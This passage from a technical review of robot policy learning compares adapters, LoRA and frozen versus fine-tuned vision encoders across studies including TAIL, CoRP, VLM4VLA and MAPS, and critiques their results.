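Sharma and colleagues call an adaptation lossless if the model keeps its original capabilities. Adapters meet this condition because training does not change the pretrained weights $\phi$. Removing the adapters, along with the offsets that Sharma and colleagues also train for the network's normalisation parameters, restores the original encoder exactly. The same network can then be used for another task or for classifying photographs again.

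The guarantee doesn't cover the encoder with its adapters switched on. The embedding of an image $o$ is then $f_{\phi,A_t}(o)$, where $A_t$ is the adapters' weights at training step $t$. Nothing in the cloning loss keeps this embedding near $f_\phi(o)$, so the adapted features can drift and can lose information that isn't needed for the control objective, although that information remains available from the original network. Sharma and colleagues measured only task success, so how far their adapted features moved is unknown.

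A goal-distance reward has no head that could adjust when adapters change the network's features. The same image can therefore receive different rewards early and late in training, although the pretrained weights haven't changed. A builder can avoid this by computing the reward with the adapters off and the action with them on, which requires a second pass through the network. The reward then stays fixed, but so do any flaws in the pretrained distances. Fitting an adapter to the goal distance itself, or adding LoRA to a reward model, changes the reward deliberately and needs its own tests.

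### Learning tasks one after another

Sharma and colleagues trained each policy separately, so they couldn't measure how full fine-tuning affects later learning. In *TAIL*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted one policy to a sequence of tasks. The policy encoded images and instructions with CLIP, then combined recent frames with a small transformer. They first trained it on 40 kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, then adapted it to LIBERO's ten long tasks in turn, with 40 demonstrations for each.

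They compared several kinds of added module, including LoRA. A LoRA layer computes

$$x' = W^\top x + \alpha\,W_{\text{up}}^\top W_{\text{down}}^\top x,$$

where $W$ is a fixed weight matrix and $\alpha$ scales the correction, which here has rank 8. There is no nonlinearity, so a builder can merge the correction into $W$ after training and avoid any extra computation at run time. Prefix tuning instead adds trainable vectors to the sequence that each transformer layer processes.

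| Method | Success on each new task | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70% | 0 |
| Prefix tuning | 51% | 0 |
| Bottleneck adapters in every layer | 46% | 0 |
| Bottleneck adapters placed as in Sharma and colleagues | 42% | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 48% | −55 points |

The zeros follow from the design, since the robot keeps separate modules for each task and loads the right ones, so it has to know which task it is doing. Bottleneck adapters again came close to full fine-tuning, and LoRA beat it by 22 points.

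It is uncertain why LoRA did so much better than the other modules. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bottleneck in series filters out useful information. That would be true of their printed formula, which has no path around the bottleneck, but in the original design the fixed layer's full output always passes through. They also suggest that placement may matter, because LoRA changed the attention layers, where image patches exchange information, while the adapters placed as in Sharma and colleagues came only after the feed-forward layers. Liu and colleagues describe no bottom adapter in that version, so it didn't test the full design.

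The paper omits frozen features from its results because their success rate was near zero. That rate is weak evidence about frozen encoders themselves, because the transformer after them was also frozen, and only the policy head and a module that combines instructions with images were trained.

Liu and colleagues also fully fine-tuned the CLIP-based policy on the kitchen tasks, then used LoRA to adapt it to five other groups of tasks. Average success was 46%, compared with 71% when CLIP's own weights stayed fixed throughout. A policy whose image encoder started from random weights reached 41% after the same two steps. Full fine-tuning on 40 tasks, all in kitchens, had apparently removed most of CLIP's benefit for learning new tasks.

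LoRA trained 1.17% as many weights as full fine-tuning but used only 23% less GPU memory, because gradients still have to pass back through the fixed layers to reach the modules inside them.

### One set of adapters for many tasks

Separate adapters can't share what they learn. Marza, Matignon and colleagues (2024), in *Task-conditioned adaptation of visual features in multi-task policy learning*, used a single set for 12 tasks from Adroit, DeepMind Control and Metaworld, and gave each adapter a learned list of numbers $e$ that identifies the task:

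$$s_l = \phi_l(s_{l-1}) + \alpha_l\big(\phi_l(s_{l-1}),\,e\big).$$

Here $s_l$ denotes the features after layer $l$, $\phi_l$ is a fixed layer of VC-1, and $\alpha_l$ is that layer's adapter. VC-1 is a masked autoencoder trained largely on first-person images. One policy handled all 12 tasks. The scores are averages of success rates and normalised returns.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No adapters | 42.5 |
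| Middle adapters without $e$ | 44.2 |
| Middle adapters with $e$ | 48.8 |
| Middle and top adapters with $e$ | 54.8 |

Without $e$, the middle adapters gained less than two points, which is about the spread between training runs, so their benefit depended on receiving the task information in $e$. Nearly half the total gain came from the top adapter, which sits after the encoder. With a random $e$, the score fell to 3.8, but the policy also takes $e$ as an input, so the drop can't be attributed to the visual features alone.

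For each of 15 new Metaworld tasks, Marza and colleagues searched for the $e$ that best reproduced five demonstrations, without training any weights. This worked for many tasks but failed completely on one, where the robot reached a button behind a wall but didn't press it all the way. With this approach, the same image has a different embedding for each task, so latent distances are comparable only while $e$ stays the same.

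A more recent method uses a separate adapter for each kind of scene change, rather than for each task. In *Factor-Aware Mixture-of-Experts with Pretrained Encoder for Combinatorial Generalization*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) placed adapters for changes such as lighting, colour and camera position between a frozen DINOv2 and the policy head. The head is also fixed while an adapter trains, so the adapter must turn features of a dimly lit scene, for example, into features that the head already maps to the right action. A small network then learns how to weight the adapters when several factors change at once, and a new head trains with it. On nine Metaworld tasks, average success was 54.2%, compared with 19.7% for a frozen DINOv2 without the adapters. The method also trained on extra demonstrations that varied one factor at a time, so the adapters may not account for all of the improvement.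 *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* separately supports keeping a trained head fixed. With the image encoder frozen, fine-tuning the action decoder brought no benefit at any learning rate tested.

### A frozen backbone with a better-connected head

*VLA-Adapter* can work without changing the pretrained network. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) started with a vision-language model that had half a billion parameters and no robot pretraining. They froze all of it, including its two vision encoders, and tested the policy on the same ten long LIBERO tasks as Liu and colleagues. It succeeded in 86.4% of attempts. They list 77.0% for SmolVLA, which was designed around a frozen backbone, and 0.0% for OpenVLA-OFT with its backbone frozen.

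The difference lies largely in what reaches the head. OpenVLA-OFT adds placeholder tokens to the backbone's input and passes the last layer's output at those positions to a small head. When the backbone trains, it can learn to gather the information needed for an action at those positions. The placeholders are filled with zeros and don't train, so when the backbone is frozen, nothing before the head can learn. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason for the zero result. The failure comes from this way of connecting the head to the backbone and doesn't show that the frozen features were useless.

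VLA-Adapter's head has 24 layers, one for each layer of the backbone, and every layer takes in two kinds of features:

- the backbone's own image and text features at the matching depth;
- the features at 64 extra positions called ActionQuery tokens, whose input vectors are trainable.

The frozen layers mix image and instruction information into the ActionQuery tokens as they would for any other input. As in prefix tuning, training adjusts the tokens' 64 input vectors so that the resulting features are useful for choosing actions. The head combines these features with the image and text features by cross-attention, an average weighted by how well each feature matches the current estimate of the action. It multiplies the contribution of the image and text features by $\tanh(g)$, where $g$ starts at zero, so they enter gradually, like an adapter's correction.

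Wang and colleagues compared feature sources only while also fine-tuning the backbone with LoRA. Image and text features gave 85.8% from the last layer and 90.6% from all layers. ActionQuery features gave 90.2% from the last layer and 92.6% from all layers, and the full combination gave 95.0%. The best single layer for image and text features was a middle one, at 89.8%. Parisi and colleagues had found a similar advantage for earlier layers in fine motor control, which suggests that those layers retain some of the detail missing from a frozen encoder's output.

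The comparison between frozen models is not well controlled. SmolVLA has a different backbone and head from VLA-Adapter, and its 77.0% is the same figure that Wang and colleagues list in their general table of published results. VLA-Adapter's head is also large, at 97 million parameters, so its size may matter as well as its connections. LoRA still added 8.6 points to the frozen result. Because Wang and colleagues froze the vision encoders and the language model together, their results don't show which of them needed to change.

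## What a frozen encoder leaves out: a controlled test with a small policy

To study the vision encoder on its own, Chen and colleagues built CoRP (Compressed Representation Policy), a policy in which they could vary one property of the encoder at a time. It has only 48.9 million parameters and contains no vision-language model or video generator. With a fine-tuned encoder, it reaches 97.0% success on LIBERO, about the same as the 97.1% they list for the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA-OFT, so they can measure the effect of freezing against a strong baseline.

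### From camera image to action

CoRP's encoder is ViT-S/14, the smallest DINOv2 network, with 22.1 million weights. It receives only the current frame and outputs 384 features for each of the image's 256 patches.

The module that condenses these patches, called a resampler, has 48 trainable query vectors $q_k$ for each camera. Each query produces one token, a list of 768 numbers. The instruction's embedding $\bar u$ rescales and shifts every query, and each query then takes a weighted average over the patches $x_p$. Leaving out the multiple attention heads and the final normalisation,

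$$\tilde q_k = q_k \odot \big(1+\gamma(\bar u)\big) + \eta(\bar u), \qquad r_k = \sum_{p=1}^{256} \alpha_{kp}\, W x_p .$$

The weights $\alpha_{kp}$ sum to one and are largest for the patches that best match the adjusted query, and $W$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are trainable. The resampler can learn which patches to weight most heavily for a given instruction, but it can only average linear projections of the patch features, so it has little ability to compute new features from them.

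The action generator is a single transformer block with about 12 million parameters. It takes in these tokens, the instruction and the robot's own state, and produces 12 actions at a time. Chen and colleagues trained it by flow matching, which mixes a recorded action sequence $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ and trains the generator to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded actions:

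$$a^\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau a, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\left\| v_\theta(a^\tau,\tau \mid z) - (a-\epsilon)\right\|^2 .$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded actions), and $z$ denotes all the generator's inputs. At run time, the generator starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in ten steps.

### Frozen, fine-tuned and random encoders

Chen and colleagues trained each version on all 40 LIBERO tasks and tested it 50 times on each, for a total of 2,000 attempts per version. The last two columns come from a probe, explained below.

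| Encoder | Training | Success | Probe $R^2$ | Probe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | Fine-tuned | 97.0% | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | Frozen | 77.2% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| ViT-S/14, random start | From scratch | 78.1% | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet labels | Fine-tuned | 74.5% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-34, random start | From scratch | 82.1% | 0.54 | 0.12 |

The frozen DINOv2 encoder did no better than the same network trained from scratch, so freezing removed all the benefit of pretraining. The two differed by 0.9 points, which is within chance variation for 2,000 attempts.

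The network trained from scratch and the frozen DINOv2 probably failed for different reasons. The network trained from scratch reached a lower training loss than the fine-tuned DINOv2 but acted worse, which suggests overfitting. The frozen DINOv2 had a higher training loss than the fine-tuned one, so it fit even its training demonstrations less closely. Either the frozen features lacked information the policy needed, or the small network after them couldn't extract it.

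The frozen version may also have differed from the default policy in more than its vision encoder. Chen and colleagues list only the resampler, a small language adapter and the action generator as trainable in that version. If the list is complete, the text encoder was frozen too, although it is trained in the default policy. The policy has only 40 instructions to distinguish, so this difference probably explains little of the gap.

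*DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (Egbe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a smaller comparison, testing a small DINOv3 transformer and a ResNet-18 on four simulated tasks. Here too, fine-tuning beat freezing for both networks on three tasks, and every version had a perfect score on the fourth. On Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the transformer scored 0.39 frozen, 0.67 trained from scratch and 0.84 fine-tuned. The published configuration lists ten test attempts and one random seed, so the individual scores are rough.

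### What the action probe can show

To find out what the frozen features lacked, Chen and colleagues fixed each trained encoder and resampler, then trained a small network to predict the next 12 actions from the visual tokens alone. It learned from 80% of each task's episodes and predicted actions in the other 20%. They scored the predictions $\hat a$ by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|\hat a - a\|^2}{\|a-\bar a\|^2},$$

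where $\bar a$ is the average action sequence. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The error column gives the mean absolute error as a share of each action dimension's usual range.

Fine-tuning raised $R^2$ from 0.24 to 0.81 and more than halved the error. Chen and colleagues conclude that frozen features keep much less of the detail relevant to actions. That holds for the 48 tokens given to the probe, but not necessarily for DINOv2's output. The resampler, which comes before the probe, may have discarded or averaged away detail that the 256 patches still contained. Training a probe directly on the patches would show whether it did.

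The probe's test was probably also easier for the fine-tuned encoder. Chen and colleagues trained the policies on every LIBERO episode, apparently including those they later used to test the probe. The fine-tuned encoder could therefore have learned features tied to the recorded actions in the test frames, while the frozen encoder could not. The resampler trained on those frames in both versions. The difference in $R^2$ may be smaller on new episodes.

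The probe also predicts success poorly. The frozen DINOv2 and the transformer trained from scratch succeeded about equally often, although the probe's $R^2$ was 0.24 for DINOv2 and 0.59 for the transformer. One possible reason is that the action generator, unlike the probe, receives the robot's state directly, which may make up for some of what the frozen features lack. The probe also predicts actions only for recorded frames, while a robot that makes small errors soon faces situations the demonstrations don't contain.

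### A pretrained ResNet that did worse

ImageNet pretraining lowered the ResNet's success from 82.1% to 74.5%, even though it raised $R^2$ from 0.54 to 0.73. The fall came from LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten tasks that share one scene and differ only in the instruction, where success dropped from 72.8% to 37.0%. Pretraining raised average success on the other three groups from 85.2% to 87.0%, with a ten-point gain on the long tasks.

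So the result is weak evidence against ImageNet features in general. In *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that ImageNet weights helped a fine-tuned ResNet-18 on six simulated tasks. The relative gain was 40.5% with a standard feature-pooling method and 27% with their own. The problem in CoRP may be linking an instruction to the right object when several tasks share a scene.

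Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the weaker policies recognize the task but lack the fine visual detail to do it. Their evidence is that a small classifier identified the task from the visual tokens with 100% accuracy for all four fine-tuned or from-scratch encoders, including the ResNet that succeeded only 37.0% of the time on LIBERO-Goal. But the classifier could rely on the instruction, which reaches those tokens. The instruction adjusts the resampler's queries, and the visual tokens can also take in information from the instruction's tokens in the transformer block, before the classifier reads them. When Chen and colleagues removed the language input, the classifier's accuracy on LIBERO-Goal fell to 8.6%, about chance. The perfect accuracy therefore shows that the instruction reached the tokens, but not whether the weaker policies failed because they lacked visual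 detail or because they didn't connect the instruction with the image.

Another experiment supports the second possibility. Chen and colleagues kept the image the same and swapped the instruction, which changed the visual tokens by 49.7% in the default policy. In a version without the resampler, where all 256 patches went to the action generator, the tokens changed by only 5.4%, and success on LIBERO-Goal was 55.8%, compared with 95.8% for the default policy. Both versions used a fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder, so how the policy selects features can matter as much as how the encoder is trained. They report only the overall average for the frozen encoder, so it is unclear whether the policy with that encoder also failed mainly on LIBERO-Goal.

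### How far the freezing result extends

Each version was trained once, using the same random seed. A gap of 19.8 points is unlikely to come from the seed alone, but the ResNet's 7.6-point drop depends so heavily on one group of tasks that the test needs repeating.

LIBERO's test scenes also follow the same distribution as its demonstrations. This favours fine-tuning, because the policy's test performance doesn't drop if its encoder gets worse at handling other lighting, backgrounds or objects. The experiment measures how much freezing lowers performance in familiar scenes, but it doesn't test the effect of fine-tuning in unfamiliar ones.

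CoRP was also trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-robot data and run on real robots, where it put a spoon in a bowl in nine of ten attempts. None of the real-robot policies had a frozen encoder, so these trials don't show the effect of freezing. The small policy's result may not hold for much larger models either, since experiments with billion-parameter models have produced conflicting evidence on whether to freeze.

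### Frames that look alike but need different actions

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, describe more specifically what frozen features lack. When a gripper stops and closes around an object, only a few pixels change. Frames of the gripper descending to a block and later rising with it differ mainly in the block's height. Pretrained encoders give such frames nearly the same embedding, so the policy head has to produce different actions from almost identical inputs.

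The test covered 14 frozen encoders on ten Metaworld tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task and five training runs each. Average success rose significantly when the policy head's input also included 64 sine and cosine values computed from the number of steps since the attempt began. This worked better than giving the head three recent embeddings and the differences between them, probably because those differences were often close to zero. The added values helped even R3M and VIP, which had been trained using the order of video frames.

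Adding a clock works around the encoder's weakness, but this test doesn't show that fine-tuning would fix it, because every encoder stayed frozen. A clock can also supply information that no single image contains, such as whether an empty gripper is moving down or up. It may work unusually well here because scripted controllers produced the demonstrations and probably moved at a regular pace. If a robot fumbled a grasp, the clock would no longer match its progress through the task.

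CoRP offers some indirect support. In a two-dimensional map of its visual tokens, frames from the same stage of a task were closer together after fine-tuning, and their order from early to late was clearer. CoRP has no clock or frame history, so its fine-tuned encoder must have found cues to the task stage in single images. However, such maps can distort distances, and Chen and colleagues did not measure this effect of fine-tuning.

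Tsagkas and colleagues' other explanation is that an encoder's summary of the whole image contains too much irrelevant scenery. They added a single trainable query that selects among the frozen patch features, much like one of CoRP's queries but without the instruction. In unchanged scenes this raised average success only from 63.1% to 66.4%, but the gains were larger when the lighting or table texture changed. They later split the work into two papers, *The Temporal Trap* on the timing problem and *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) on the pooling method. The second paper argues for keeping the encoder frozen so that training can't dilute its general features, a benefit CoRP's tests could not have detected.

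Selecting features was not enough on harder tasks. When Wang and colleagues tried the same pooling method with a frozen ResNet-18 on MimicGen, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, success was near zero. When they trained the encoder as well, success averaged 36.0%. Their images were only 76 pixels wide, so the network's last layer produced a 3 × 3 grid in which each cell drew on the whole image. Their own method, FocusPool, reached 52.7% by reading a 10 × 10 grid from an earlier layer and using the robot's state to select which regions to use. The early layers were trainable too, so it is unknown whether they would have been good enough if frozen.

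### An encoder that takes part in the decision

A frozen encoder may also fall short because it leaves more work to the head. *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that an encoder trained together with its policy not only describes the scene but also helps choose the action.

They first compared four frozen encoders with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, using four kinds of policy head on four simulated tasks. The frozen encoders averaged 0.47 and the ResNet 0.86. VIP, the weakest frozen encoder, lowered the frozen average, but even the best, pretrained on ImageNet, averaged only 0.64. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the ResNet had a pooling layer that outputs the positions of features, while the frozen encoders apparently kept their original outputs. Parisi and colleagues had already shown how much spatial detail matters.

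In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues swapped encoders between two tasks with similar scenes but different actions. In the real-robot version, one policy learned to reach for a ball and the other to pick it up and drop it in a bucket. They froze the encoder from the first policy and trained a new head on it for the second task. They reasoned that the swap should do little harm if an encoder only describes the scene.

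| Second task | Policy head | Swapped encoder, frozen | Encoder trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | Simple cloning | 5% | 35% |
| Nut assembly | Diffusion policy | 35% | 54% |
| Pick and place | Simple cloning | 1% | 12% |
| Pick and place | Diffusion policy | 10% | 36% |
| Real ball and bucket | Simple cloning | 0% | 70% |
| Real ball and bucket | Diffusion policy | 0% | 100% |

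The swap clearly did harm, but the statistical test behind the claim is unsound. The test averages the absolute difference between the two policies' results in each trial and counts the policies as different if that average exceeds 0.05. If each trial is a success or a failure, two equally good policies that each succeed half the time would get different results in about half the trials, so the test would wrongly count them as different. The success rates are better evidence that the swap did harm.

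These results show that the encoders had specialised, but not that they take part in decisions. Reaching for a ball doesn't require representing a bucket, so an encoder trained only on that task may not have given the new head the bucket's position. The experiment also didn't test a new head fitted to a frozen encoder trained on the second task. Without this control, we can't rule out that some of the loss came from training the head separately.

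The argument is still a reason to read CoRP's probe differently. A small probe may predict actions well from fine-tuned tokens because the encoder has already done part of the calculation. The frozen features might contain the same information but need a larger head to extract it. When Chen and colleagues used three blocks instead of one in the action generator, success rose from 97.0% to 98.4%, but they tested this only with the encoder fine-tuned. Testing it with a frozen encoder would help show whether the frozen features lack the information or only need more processing.

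Results from the two studies also differ on whether pretraining is worthwhile when the encoder isn't frozen. With a simple cloning head, Wang and colleagues' pretrained encoders averaged 0.26 when frozen and 0.61 when fine-tuned, while a ResNet trained from scratch reached 0.68. In CoRP, fine-tuned DINOv2 beat the same network trained from scratch by 18.9 points. DINOv2's training on individual patches may explain the difference, but Chen and colleagues did not test a transformer pretrained on image labels, which they name as the next experiment.

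## Freezing the vision encoder in vision-language-action models: results that disagree

A vision-language-action model has a language model, often with billions of weights, between its vision encoder and its actions. CoRP had only a resampler and one transformer block there, so a larger model might extract information from frozen features that CoRP could not. Freezing the vision encoder had also usually worked better in earlier work on vision-language models (VLMs). In *OpenVLA*, Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) compared freezing with fine-tuning on robots and found that fine-tuning worked better. They suspected that pretrained features lack the fine spatial detail that precise movement needs. Later studies have found large effects in both directions.

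### OpenVLA's freezing tests

OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters. Its vision encoder combines DINOv2 with SigLIP, a network trained on captioned images much as CLIP was. Its language model outputs each action as a string of tokens, so it needs no separate action head.

Early in the project, Kim and colleagues used two other VLMs to settle whether to freeze the vision encoder. One used SigLIP as its encoder, and the other was a reproduction of LLaVA v1.5. They trained both on BridgeData V2, a collection of more than 50,000 demonstrations by a small WidowX arm, and tested them on a real arm.

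| Tasks | SigLIP model, frozen | SigLIP model, fine-tuned | LLaVA, frozen | LLaVA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks with one object to move (20 attempts) | 85% | 95% | 25% | 90% |
| Five tasks that require picking the named object (20 attempts) | 30% | 55% | not completed | 55% |

The researchers stopped testing the frozen LLaVA policy because it almost never succeeded and moved erratically. In the tests that both versions completed, policies with fine-tuned encoders succeeded 80.0% of the time and those with frozen encoders 46.7%. The fine-tuned policies had 20 more successes in total, 13 of them from LLaVA. The SigLIP policy succeeded in 30 of 40 trials when fine-tuned and 23 of 40 when frozen, a difference that could be due to chance.

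In a later experiment, Kim and colleagues started from a smaller version of OpenVLA that had SigLIP as its only encoder and had already learned from a large mixture of robot data. They adapted it to a different arm, a Franka, using 10 to 150 demonstrations per task.

| What trains | Weights trained (millions) | Success | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7,188 | 69.7% | 163 GB |
| Everything except the vision encoder | 6,760 | 47.0% | 156 GB |
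| Vision encoder, token embeddings, last language layer | 914 | 62.1% | 64 GB |
| Token embeddings, last language layer | 465 | 30.3% | 51 GB |
| LoRA (rank 32) in every linear layer | 98 | 68.2% | 60 GB |

Each figure comes from 33 attempts and has a standard error of six to eight points. LoRA matched full fine-tuning while training 1.4% as many weights. Freezing only the vision encoder saved almost no memory, because most of the weights are in the language model.

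Freezing the encoder lowered the overall success rate by about 23 percentage points, even though the encoder had already been trained on robot data. The whole loss came from familiar conditions, where full fine-tuning succeeded in 84% of 22 attempts and the frozen version in 45%. In unfamiliar conditions the frozen version did slightly better, 50% against 41%, but that is a difference of one success in 11 attempts. This is only weak evidence that freezing trades performance in familiar scenes for robustness elsewhere.

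### Three backbones with the same small head

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *VLM4VLA*. They turned each VLM into a policy by adding one trainable token to its input and attaching a small head that converts the output at that token into actions. The policy receives only a single camera image and the instruction, without the robot's own state.

The experiments used two simulated benchmarks. In Calvin, the policies trained in three versions of a tabletop scene and were tested in a fourth with different colours. The robot receives five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. SimplerEnv simulates real robot set-ups. For this benchmark, the policies trained on real images from BridgeData V2 and attempted four simulated tasks 24 times each.

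| Backbone | Calvin: all trained | Calvin: vision frozen | Calvin: from scratch | SimplerEnv: all trained | SimplerEnv: vision frozen | SimplerEnv: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 1.38 | 48.0% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 1.77 | 46.8% | 25.5% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 55.3% | 13.3% | 14.5% |

Freezing the vision encoder lowered scores by 1.0 to 3.0 tasks on Calvin and by 21 to 42 points on SimplerEnv. A larger language model did not make up for the loss. The 7B model with a frozen encoder still had 7.6 billion trainable weights, twice as many as the entire 3B model, but it did much worse than the fully trained 3B model. Larger images didn't help either, and the frozen 3B policy's Calvin score fell from 2.86 to 2.72 when Zhang and colleagues raised the image width from 224 to 768 pixels.

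Surprisingly, PaliGemma with its vision encoder frozen did worse on Calvin than the same network trained from scratch. Missing visual detail may not be the only cause, because the published learning-rate sweep covers fully trained policies, and a policy with a frozen encoder may need different settings.

Freezing the word embeddings, which are only the lookup table that turns each piece of text into numbers, lowered performance by at most 0.18 tasks on Calvin and three points on SimplerEnv. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision, rather than language, is the main bottleneck. But the language model's own layers were trained in every version, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of freezing them.

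### What the encoder gains from robot data

A web-trained encoder might fail because simulated scenes look unlike photographs, or because features useful for answering questions about images are less useful for controlling a robot. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with Qwen3-VL 4B. They first trained the VLM to predict the actions in BridgeData V2 from its real images, then built and trained the policy and tested it in SimplerEnv. In each training stage, they tried both freezing the vision encoder and training it.

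| Preparation of the VLM | Vision frozen in policy training | Vision trained in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| Action prediction, vision frozen | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| Action prediction, vision trained | 45.7% | 59.4% |

When the encoder was also trained during preparation, the policy that later used it frozen scored 18 points higher. The encoder had seen only real images, so the gain can't have come from learning how simulated scenes look. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to information about actions. The encoder may also have adapted to the appearance of BridgeData's arm and kitchens. The experiments can't rule this out, because no version trained the encoder on the same images without actions. In the TOTO benchmark, self-supervised training on robot images was enough to improve an encoder that was then frozen.

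Seven other kinds of preliminary training, including pointing at objects, answering spatial questions and predicting depth, left Calvin scores about the same or slightly lower. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all the weights were trained afterwards, and under that condition even action prediction added only three points on SimplerEnv.

Here, the encoder's preparation and the policy's training used the same dataset. In Kim and colleagues' Franka experiment, the encoder had been trained on robot data but was then used with a new arm and a new table, and freezing it still hurt performance. Training an encoder on robot data may therefore make it safe to freeze only for set-ups close to those in that data.

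### Similar scenes and similar movements

Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, looked for a change in the features that could explain the loss from freezing. Their measure, S², is high if scenes with similar features call for similar movements. They chose one frame from each of 6,000 recorded robot episodes and averaged the model's output features for that frame and its instruction. For each episode $i$, they found the ten others with the most similar features, $F_i$, and the ten whose next arm movements were most similar, $M_i$. The basic score is the average overlap between the two sets:

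$$m = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|F_i \cap M_i\right|, \qquad N=6000,\; k=10 .$$

S² is a centred and normalised version of this overlap. Across 12 vision-language-action models, it had a correlation of 0.72 with success in SimplerEnv.

Xie and colleagues then trained two policies with Zhang and colleagues' recipe and the 3B Qwen2.5-VL backbone. Freezing the vision encoder lowered S² by 41%, from 0.0245 to 0.0144, and the success rate by 40%. They infer that fine-tuning helps by bringing the features closer to the structure of movement, and that freezing prevents this.

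Before any robot training, the same VLM scored 0.0188, so the policy with frozen vision ended below its starting point. Since its vision encoder could not have changed, the decline must have arisen in the language model, perhaps because training pushed it to fit actions to features that didn't suit them.

It is less clear whether this decline caused the failures. S² averages the features of all the image and text tokens, while the action head reads only the extra action token. The two policies also came from different points in training, step 10,000 for the trained encoder and step 30,000 for the frozen one. And π0 had the lowest S² of the 12 models but succeeded more often than four of them.

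### MAPS: freezing vision helps, freezing language ruins the policy

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported nearly the opposite result in *MAPS*, two months before VLM4VLA appeared, using the same simulator and BridgeData V2 training set. For these tests they used MiniVLA-OFT, a small relative of OpenVLA. It keeps both DINOv2 and SigLIP but has a language model of only half a billion parameters, and its head outputs continuous actions. On LIBERO they used VLA-Adapter, which they trained on 90 tasks and tested on those tasks and 40 new ones. Neither model had earlier robot training.

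The table gives success rates in per cent. The shifted SimplerEnv tests have new surroundings, new objects or new types of object.

| Frozen part | SimplerEnv, familiar | SimplerEnv, shifted | LIBERO, familiar | LIBERO, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 8.9 | 83.0 | 2.5 |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP | 20.0 | 15.0 | 92.0 | 2.3 |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5 | 33.6 | 89.0 | 3.0 |
| SigLIP only | 31.0 | 29.7 | 73.0 | 1.0 |
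| Early language layers | 0.0 | 2.2 | 91.0 | 4.5 |
| All language layers | 0.0 | 1.2 | 29.0 | 1.5 |
| All vision and language layers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.3 |

Freezing one or both vision encoders helped on SimplerEnv, and freezing only one helped more than freezing both. Freezing encoders also helped on the familiar LIBERO tasks, except that freezing SigLIP alone lowered performance by ten points. Every policy failed almost completely on the new LIBERO tasks, so we can't learn much about freezing from those results. Freezing the whole language model ruined the policy on SimplerEnv and lowered performance on the familiar LIBERO tasks by 54 points.

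Huang and colleagues also describe a LIBERO trial in which the policy with a frozen vision encoder picked up a bowl but couldn't place it accurately on a plate. This failure fits Kim and colleagues' suspicion about missing spatial detail, even though freezing raised the average score.

The SimplerEnv gains start from a very weak baseline. MiniVLA-OFT succeeded only 13.5% of the time when the whole model was trained, while the fully trained policies in Zhang and colleagues' freezing tests reached 47 to 55% on the same benchmark. With the vision encoder frozen, the results are much closer, at 20% for MiniVLA-OFT and 13 to 28% for Zhang and colleagues' backbones. The two studies therefore differ mainly on how well full fine-tuning works.

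Full fine-tuning doesn't always fail with this backbone. MiniVLA-VQ, which differs mainly in representing actions as discrete codes, reached 44.0% with every weight trained. Huang and colleagues ran their freezing tests on the variant that performed worst under full fine-tuning.

### A different limit for each part of the network

Huang and colleagues concluded that vision should stay closer to its pretrained weights than language, but that fixing any part completely is too rigid. Their method, also called MAPS, lets every layer train and then partly undoes some of the steps. Let $\theta_0$ be a layer's pretrained weights and $\tilde\theta_t$ its weights after an ordinary training step. The corrected weights are

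$$\theta_t = \tilde\theta_t - \lambda_k\, r_t\,(\tilde\theta_t-\theta_0), \qquad r_t = \frac{\max(0,\;\gamma_t-\gamma_{t-1})}{\gamma_t},$$

where $\gamma_{t-1}$ and $\gamma_t$ are the layer's distances from $\theta_0$ before and after the step. If $\lambda_k=0$, the layer trains normally. If $\lambda_k=1$, the correction removes exactly the distance that the step added. The strength falls in a straight line along the network, from its maximum at the start of DINOv2 to zero at the end of the language model.

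The correction applies only if the gradient indicates that moving back towards $\theta_0$ would also lower the loss. A layer can therefore still move far from its pretrained weights if training on the robot data keeps pushing it in that direction, so the limit is much softer than freezing. The correction acts on the weights, unlike methods that align an encoder's features with those of a frozen teacher. It also lets the action loss update the whole backbone, which knowledge insulation prevents.

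| Policy | Familiar: without MAPS | Familiar: with MAPS | Shifted: without MAPS | Shifted: with MAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA-OFT, SimplerEnv | 13.5% | 30.0% | 8.9% | 35.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (trained with LoRA), SimplerEnv | 23.0% | 23.0% | 8.7% | 17.1% |
| MiniVLA-VQ, SimplerEnv | 44.0% | 42.5% | 32.9% | 34.4% |
| MiniVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 40.0% | 72.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% |

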